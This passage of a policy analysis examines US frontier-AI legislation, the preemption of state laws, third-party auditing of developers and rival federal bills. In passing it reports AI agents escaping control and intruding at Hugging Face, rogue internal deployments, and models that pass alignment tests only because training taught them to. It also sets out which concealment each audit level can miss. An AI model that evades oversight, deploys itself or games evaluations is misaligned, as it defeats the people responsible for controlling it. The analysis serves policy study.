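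The threat to individuals is probably more effective. Anyone who willfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General could also get a court injunction by showing that a violation had occurred or was about to, and an executive who defied the injunction could be held in contempt. Enforcement depends on the government finding out about violations, which would be hard if a company secretly kept using a suspended model on its own machines.

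### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

IVOs must apply a benchmark called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the model's catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. To issue an emergency order, the Secretary has to find only that an imminent catastrophic risk exists, and does not have to weigh that risk against the model's benefits.

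In principle the benchmark is sensible. It demands more caution as the possible harm grows, which a fixed line at 50 deaths does not. The difficulty is putting numbers into it. Suppose that a model promises $200 billion in benefits and that the worst realistic outcome is a pandemic that kills 10 million people. At $10 million per life, somewhat less than US agencies typically use in cost-benefit analysis, the pandemic would cost $100 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the probability of the pandemic is below

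$200 billion / $100 trillion = 0.2%.

An IVO that estimated the probability at 1 in 10,000 would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and easily approve the precautions, while one that estimated it at 1 in 100 would calculate $1 trillion and reject them. Competent people could defend either estimate. They could not settle the disagreement from experience, because they would need about 1,500 comparable releases without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the probability was below 0.2%.

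Extinction makes the test stricter and even harder to apply. At the same value per life, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so $200 billion in benefits would justify at most a 1 in 400,000 chance of extinction. No evaluation method can distinguish a risk of that size from one ten times larger. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born.

Estimates of the benefits are hardly more reliable, and most of the information about them would come from the developer. A company that expected its model to cure several cancers could use that forecast to justify a large risk. The bill does not specify whether profits count as a benefit. It also does not specify whether an assessor should compare the model with having no model or with a similar one that a competitor will release a month later.

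Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem and set fixed goals. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of sudden death from other accidents. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there is no equivalent data for AI yet. An IVO would probably have to use simpler rules, such as requiring strong protection for the weights of any model that can substantially help a novice make a pathogen. The Under Secretary could write such rules into the minimum requirements for assessments, which would at least lead different IVOs to similar conclusions.

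### An office created in one line

All this depends on the Under Secretary. Item 21 in the July bill's list of definitions states that the Secretary of Commerce shall appoint this official. No other provision establishes an office for the Under Secretary, authorizes a budget, or allows experts to be hired outside the normal civil service rules.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, contrasts this with the office's long list of duties. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing rules for IVOs, and the criteria for when a change to a model or framework is large enough to matter. Each rule would need public notice and comment, which often takes federal agencies more than a year. The office would also have to review every incident report from a developer, judge the technical plans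 of would-be IVOs, settle disputes over redactions, and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. Developers would pay fees, but these could cover only the cost of running the register.

The June draft had provided for a director of CAISI and $100 million a year, five times the sum in the House Science Committee's bill for the center. The comparison makes the July version look worse than it is, because the figure in such a bill usually sets only a ceiling, and Congress decides each year how much to provide. The Commerce Secretary could also lend the new office staff from elsewhere in the department, though CAISI, the obvious source, had few people to spare. If the office missed its deadlines, it would have no standards to enforce, and there would be no licensed IVOs to raise an alarm. The duty to hire an IVO might never take effect, because it begins only a year after the Under Secretary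 licenses the first one with room for clients.

The Under Secretary would also have little independence. The Secretary could appoint a political ally to the post without Senate approval, and could issue or refuse an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill requires the Secretary to notify Congress of each order within three days, but not when the Secretary receives an IVO's referral and does nothing, even though wrongly failing to act is the more worrying mistake if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

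### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, was controversial before Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and asked for a legislative proposal for a single national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed court victories or an act of Congress.

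The June draft would have broadly preempted state laws for three years. It covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected this to include a California law on publishing summaries of training data. Trahan's office also said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave California's and Illinois's laws in place, which is hard to reconcile with the office's account. The Examiner article also quotes opponents of preemption, including Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies. According to Roll Call, a safety group said the plan did too little about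 the dangers of advanced AI.

In July the sponsors narrowed the preemption to outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, enforce privacy and consumer law, and decide which AI systems their agencies buy. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced that the change had won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the earlier version. The sponsors also dropped the June version's three-year limit, making the preemption permanent.

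The existing state laws deal with exactly these three subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The Act's text is less clear. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI should survive either way, because it relies on general laws that apply to every business.

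The July wording could also leave states free to slow a developer down but unable to require a safety report from it. California's November proposal for compulsory independent testing would clearly fall within the ban. SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that developers may spend on AI research, does not mainly concern disclosure, audits or incidents, so much of it might fall outside the ban. Courts might still block such a law if they thought it conflicted with the federal scheme.

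The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends a uniform national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Developers release the same model in all 50 states, and filing three incident reports with different deadlines does not make people proportionately safer. On most points the federal rules would also be stricter than SB 53. The patchwork argument is weaker while only three states have such laws and their terms are nearly identical.

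A more serious objection is that the bill would preempt state laws before its own requirements take effect. In one of the endorsements that Trahan's office collected, reproduced by Capitol Releases, the endorser asks Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. If the July text became law on January 1, 2027, the preemption would apply that day, because the section on state laws has no later starting date. The federal channel for incident reports would be due by June 30, and frameworks and audits would not be compulsory until January 1, 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO at the end of 2027, very large developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one. For a year, then, there might be no American law requiring a leading developer to have a safety framework, and the gap could last longer if the office were underfunded. Congress could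 fix this by adding a sentence that delays each part of the preemption until the matching federal duty is in force.

### The November revisions

Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that in August, after the Hugging Face incident, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add language on containing models and to hold a committee session in September to amend the bill.

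Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, and Targeted News Service reported that the full text would follow. The revisions respond to several of the criticisms of the July bill. The Senate would have to confirm the head of the new office, who would then have their own public mandate and be somewhat harder to ignore. Confirmation would also take time, and a lot of work can stall while a post is vacant, as happened at CAISI.

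The update also adds corrective orders. If these can require a particular repair, the office could use them against a company that rejects an IVO's advice, without having to claim that a catastrophe is imminent. Officials would probably use this power far more often than the emergency order, because few would shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users over carelessly stored weights, but many would order the developer to store them properly.

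Developers would also have to report near misses. Aviation regulators learn a lot from such reports, because near misses are much more common than crashes and usually have the same causes. These reports should capture events like the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June, provided that staff recognize them.

The last major change preserves stronger state laws. Federal law would then set a minimum that California could exceed, and the gap between state and federal rules would mostly disappear. Developers would lose much of the uniformity that made the bill attractive to them, and perhaps to Obernolte, whose office had presented a single national standard as one of the bill's purposes. The sponsors have little time to resolve this, because the bill expires if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Trahan will probably have to introduce the revised version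 in the next Congress.

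## Private auditors and the problem of who pays them

Illinois's SB 315, the FRONTIER Act and California's November recommendations all rely on private bodies to check developers' safety practices. This is partly because governments have struggled to hire enough people who understand frontier models, as the small staffs of CAISI and the EU's AI Office suggest. But the company being audited usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client.

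### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing developers. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and later cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that opened publicly in January 2026. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute mainly aims to make such audits possible and universal, not to carry them out itself. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Several of Brundage's coauthors work for organizations that could win auditing contracts, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

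The plan would have auditors examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions, protects its model weights, and uses its computing hardware. An auditor who tests only the flagship chatbot may correctly find it safe but miss an unreleased research model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards, which is the kind of model that posed the danger in July.

Checking the hardware can expose a secret project. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips of the kind described earlier, and its declared work accounts for 80,000 of them. In 100 days the other 20,000 could perform

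20,000 × 3.5 × 10^21 = 7 × 10^25

useful operations, seven times the European threshold. They would pass California's in less than five months. An auditor who had only the company's list of models would never know to ask about them.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

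| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; deeper access to key systems, unredacted safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sloppy practices; selective reporting of test results; broken release rules | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
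| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, and a right to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

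The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An AAL-4 audit could establish with near certainty that a developer had kept its promises, even if those promises did little to protect the public.

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be achieved by the middle of that year, and the higher levels in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 for the most advanced. That is a realistic start, but AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditor. A company has the strongest motive to deceive when its model is both dangerous and extremely valuable, so preventing a catastrophe would eventually require AAL-3 or higher.

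Cost is not much of an obstacle. An audit at $5 million a year would be less than 4% of the cost of the $140 million training run in the earlier example. Companies worry more about their secrets, with some reason, because an auditor with deep access becomes another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but counts both incidents as near misses.

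### What METR does, and on what terms

METR is the best-known private evaluator of frontier models. It published a note, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, to correct the impression that it was an auditor, though Brundage and colleagues now count one of its reviews of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. Donations fund METR. Developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure usage, but it took no fee from Anthropic for the reviews described here.

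METR's terms have varied widely, even with one company in one year. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it through the interface that customers' software uses. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of misalignment risk using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review but redacted nothing.

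On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that six METR staff received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

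In its most detailed public assessment so far, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before a company has safeguards for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

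METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

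The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR won the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The assessment involved eleven weeks of work and interviews, more than a typical AAL-1 audit, but it covered only one question, and METR had less access than AAL-2 requires.

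It still turned up something that outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's publications. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

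METR has also criticized Anthropic more directly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier risk report from the company did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. An evaluator that takes no fee can therefore be blunt, but it still needs the company to give it access again, and no law requires Anthropic or any other company to do so. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that involved contact with METR, probably made employees at other companies less willing to talk to evaluators.

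No one has to act on what METR finds, either. Earlier in 2026, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing. OpenAI's agents broke out a few weeks after the period the progress report covers.

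### How paying clients corrupt a verdict

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show what can go wrong when a company pays its own evaluator. Banks that bundled mortgages into securities needed a rating agency to certify the securities as safe. A bank could show the same deal to several agencies and hire the one that promised the best rating, so an agency that insisted on a lower one lost the fee. Banks also learned how the agencies' models worked and designed securities that barely passed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the crash for the US government, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006.

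Greed was one cause, but the agencies also had little experience of these securities and badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country. Some analysts probably believed their own ratings. That makes the case more relevant to AI, because a lenient auditor is hardest to catch when nobody knows the correct answer. An AI company's auditor could try to keep its client without lying, by always choosing the more reassuring of two defensible interpretations.

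### The trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of another arrangement. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

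In the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover the cost of proper testing. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

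Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, whereas back-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that they had already known how to measure pollution.

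Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. Because the trial changed several things at once, it cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the back-checks.

### How far the result carries over to AI

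The finding about incentives probably carries over well, since nothing about it is specific to air pollution. Back-checks are harder to carry over. An engineer can put a probe into a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no instrument measures the probability that a model will escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July incident, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that models may do well on companies' alignment tests simply because training taught them to, and that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measuring what models can do is also becoming harder.

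A second auditor could still rerun a sample of the company's tests, count its chips, try to steal the model's weights, or find out whether managers followed their own rules before a release. AI is in one respect easier to recheck than pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day while a stored copy of a model stays the same. The law would have to make companies keep that copy. These back-checks would catch an auditor who skipped the work or invented a result, but not one whose judgment was too generous.

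For those questions of judgment, Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge which evaluators are good. This would partly serve as a back-check, at little cost to the government. But it conflicts with commercial secrecy, as the redactions in METR's November assessment show. A compromise would be to give the unredacted evidence to a rival team and let it publish whether it agreed.

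Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a pool of auditors to draw from, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models and perhaps two or three groups could audit them thoroughly, so a random draw would often pick the same auditor. Gujarat's regulator could punish the plants, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act lets a developer reject its inspector's advice, so a more honest inspector might change very little.

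### Ways to loosen the tie

Legislators have turned most readily to licensing as a remedy. The FRONTIER Act would make independence a condition of an IVO's license, and California plans a similar framework. Brundage and colleagues want a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The proposed body could inspect audits, repeat some of them, and expel firms that did poor work. Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors and gives the others something to lose, but the developer still chooses its auditor.

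Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, is counting on "a competitive market of independent verifiers" (quoted in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office). He adds that the verifiers should answer for what happens in the real world. Without that condition, competition could make verification less reliable. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that ratings from the two dominant agencies became less reliable as a third gained market share, because agencies were competing to please the companies that paid them.

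Financial auditors also try to avoid relying too much on any one client, with common benchmarks at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Those limits would be hard to meet in AI. A specialist AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. It would need seven such clients to get below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers.

Having the government assign auditors would address the problem directly, because a developer that cannot choose its auditor cannot reward a lenient one. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to rate new securities. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created such a system. The rating industry had objected that officials might assign an agency with the wrong expertise or one with political connections, and the same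 objections would come up again for AI auditors. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified candidates would address most of these concerns.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, convening the founders and providing the first money. This fund would be quicker to set up than a tax, but evaluators would depend on the industry as a whole instead of on one company. A compulsory levy run by a public body would be better. At 0.01% of revenue, a company with $50 billion in sales would pay $5 million a year, about enough for an AAL-3 audit on the estimates above. Insurers could pay instead, and would have good reason to want accurate reports, but only about losses small enough for them to cover.

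Making auditors liable for false reports sounds stricter than it is. Suppose an auditor expects $10 million in fees from a client over ten years, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing them by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs it

0.3 × $10 million = $3 million.

If officials recheck one audit in five and always detect a false report, the penalty must exceed $3 million / 0.2 = $15 million to make lying unprofitable. If disputes over method mean that rechecks catch only half of false reports, the penalty must exceed $30 million. Few specialist firms could pay that, so they face a smaller version of the judgment-proof problem. Brundage and colleagues also fear that large liabilities would drive auditors away from the riskiest models. They suggest protecting auditors who follow good practice, which is sensible as long as a careless auditor can still lose its license. The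 FRONTIER Act's immunity goes further than their proposal.

Government examiners stationed inside AI companies would have no commercial tie to them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and rotates them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. METR's team at Anthropic plays a similar role, but it is private and has no legal right to be there. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments cannot match the industry's pay and partly to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI. The White House's influence over CAISI lends some support to the second reason. Even so, a few government examiners inside each leading company could watch the private auditors' work and report at once to someone with the power to act, without having to do all the testing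 themselves.

The Gujarat evidence favors having a public body assign auditors, pay them from a levy and frequently recheck their work, rather than relying on licensing and professional honor as the FRONTIER Act would.

### Are there enough people?

Too few people can do this work, and that may be the most important objection in the next few years. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and METR had no more than about 50 staff. If ten developers each needed a permanent team of 15, those 150 auditors would be a large share of the field. Developers also pay far more than nonprofits and can hire away the best evaluators. If a law required thorough audits before anyone could supply them, firms would probably use checklists instead.

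Some parts of an audit don't need AI specialists, however. Established security firms can test whether a thief could steal a company's weights, and accountants know how to trace who approved a decision. A lead auditor could hire these firms and use its own experts to examine the models. Universities have many more people with the necessary technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and professors to work on audits part-time. Auditors can also use AI to help with the reading. METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic to analyze data. But auditors need to be careful about whose AI they use, since the July investigators relied on an OpenAI model that had itself been involved in what they were investigating.

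The conflict-of-interest rules cause some of the shortage, because many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with shares in a developer from leading its audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks if they disclosed their holdings. A law could also reduce the number of evaluators needed at first by starting with the few most advanced companies. At METR's staffing level of two and a half people per company, a first round of audits at five developers would take fewer than 15 evaluators. The field could supply that many now, although each team could answer only one or two questions.

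## Rival American bills: who may stop a model, and on what proof

An auditor who finds a dangerous model can do little unless somebody has the power to stop it. Congress has passed no law granting that power, although the White House showed with the June export controls that it can improvise. Since September 2025, members of Congress, campaigners and one developer have put forward at least half a dozen alternatives to the FRONTIER Act. The proposals differ on who should decide, whether the decision should come before or after release, what must be proved, and whether the company or the government must prove it.

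The burden of proof will often decide whether a model is stopped, because whoever bears it loses when the evidence is unclear. Tests of frontier models often give unclear results.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can block a safe model or let a dangerous one through. Suppose regulators review 100 models over several years, and five of them are dangerous. The tests clear 74 models, all of them safe. Three clearly fail, and two of those are dangerous. The other 23 get ambiguous results, and three of those are dangerous.

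If developers have to prove that their models are safe, the regulator blocks all 23 ambiguous models, 20 of them needlessly. If the government has to prove danger, all 23 go on sale. Suppose that each needless delay costs the public $5 billion in lost benefits. Putting the burden on developers then costs an extra

20 × $5 billion = $100 billion,

and keeps three dangerous models off the market. That is a good bargain if each of them would have caused more than about $33 billion in harm. A pandemic would cost far more than that, but an incident near the $1 billion line in the state laws would cost far less. It therefore makes sense to put the burden on the developer for the worst dangers and on the government for the milder ones.

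The arithmetic doesn't account for how people respond to the rule. The developer holds most of the evidence, and if it wins whenever the evidence is thin, it has little reason to look for more. Officials tend to demand too much proof of safety, because the public blames them for approving a product that causes a disaster but rarely for holding back a useful one. Critics of drug regulation have made this complaint for decades.

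### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. It would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already protect nuclear weapons secrets. The bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and, unlike the state laws, has no revenue test.

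A developer could release such a model only if it took part in the program and gave the Secretary of Energy, on request, any materials the program needed, which could include the code, training data and weights. The ban applies to any release outside the developer's custody, including publication of the weights, but not to internal use. The penalty for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day. Setting a minimum rather than a maximum is unusual, but a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

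The department would run classified tests, including jailbreak attempts at least as good as those it expects from real attackers, and then give the developer a formal report on the risks. The model would not have to pass these tests, so even a developer that received an alarming report could release the model the next day, provided the developer had given officials everything they asked for.

Officials might still be able to hold a model back in practice, because the bill sets no limit on how often they can ask for more material and no deadline for finishing the tests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concluded that although the department would get no formal regulatory power, the bill would create "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into an active one. The blog also noted that the bill provides no new money. An underfunded program could delay models unintentionally.

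The bill would mainly produce evidence for Congress. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Some of its data might be hard to use, because the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any case in which a system departs from its designers' rules, which ordinary chatbots do every day. Giving the government a model's weights would also create another copy that spies could steal.

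After the summer's escapes, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax.

### A kill switch for emergencies

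The AI Kill Switch Act would leave developers free to release any model, but would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or restrict one in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face.

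The kill switch bill has steeper penalties than most rival bills. A company that defied a shutdown order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That is twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum and about 15% of daily revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. A company without a working kill switch would risk $2 million a day, even if no emergency occurred.

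The duty to prepare for orders may prove more valuable than the power to give them. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes this duty as a requirement to build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend a model. After the July intrusion, OpenAI took about a week to work out what its agents had been doing, so it could not have obeyed an order promptly.

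The government would have to show that an emergency existed, but the bill leaves much of the definition to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents count. Waiting for an emergency is reasonable when people can undo most of the damage by switching the model off. It works badly if the model has already given someone instructions for making a pathogen, and it doesn't work at all if the model's weights are on thousands of private computers.

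### The Senate talks and the coalition letter

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a more general rule. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their bill would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

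Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That would initially put much of the burden of proof on the company. If the company appealed, who had to persuade the court would be a separate question, and the answer could reverse the result.

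A duty of care would spare Congress from listing every precaution in a field that changes each month. The danger is that "reasonable" comes to mean whatever the leading companies already do. American courts have sometimes rejected common industry practice as a defense. In 1932 an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few of their competitors had radios. But judges work out such standards case by case, usually after somebody has suffered a loss.

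The negotiators also disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week, but they had not published a text by September 14.

On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders to influence these talks. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. At a minimum, they wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent evaluators to examine models before internal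 as well as external use, and states to keep the right to pass stronger laws.

The letter does not call for a power to block models or mention who should bear the burden of proof. Leaving these out probably made it easier for such different groups to sign. ARI had already taken a position in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Under that plan, a regulator would set standards that could be tightened but never loosened, and the government could step in when the standards were not enough to deal with an imminent threat, subject to prompt review by a judge. Developers would therefore have to meet the known standards, and the government would have to justify anything beyond them.

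### Approval before release

Two proposals from late 2026 go further and would let the government block a model before its release. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The bill would combine safety frameworks and incident reporting with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy argued that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

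By early December the sponsors had turned the outline into a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge it the strongest of the three serious federal bills then under consideration. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

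The draft would also let CAISI make a company state limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into them, and then hold the company to those limits. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. No other federal bill directly addresses the danger that models will improve themselves faster than anyone can test them.

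Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the same period. It would set up a full system for approving advanced models before their release. Independent verification organizations would evaluate the models, as in the FRONTIER Act. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every developer to have them.

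The main strength of prior approval is that a model is blocked until the company produces enough evidence to have it approved. If an official is busy, uncertain or afraid of a lawsuit and does nothing, the model stays blocked, whereas under an emergency power it would go ahead.

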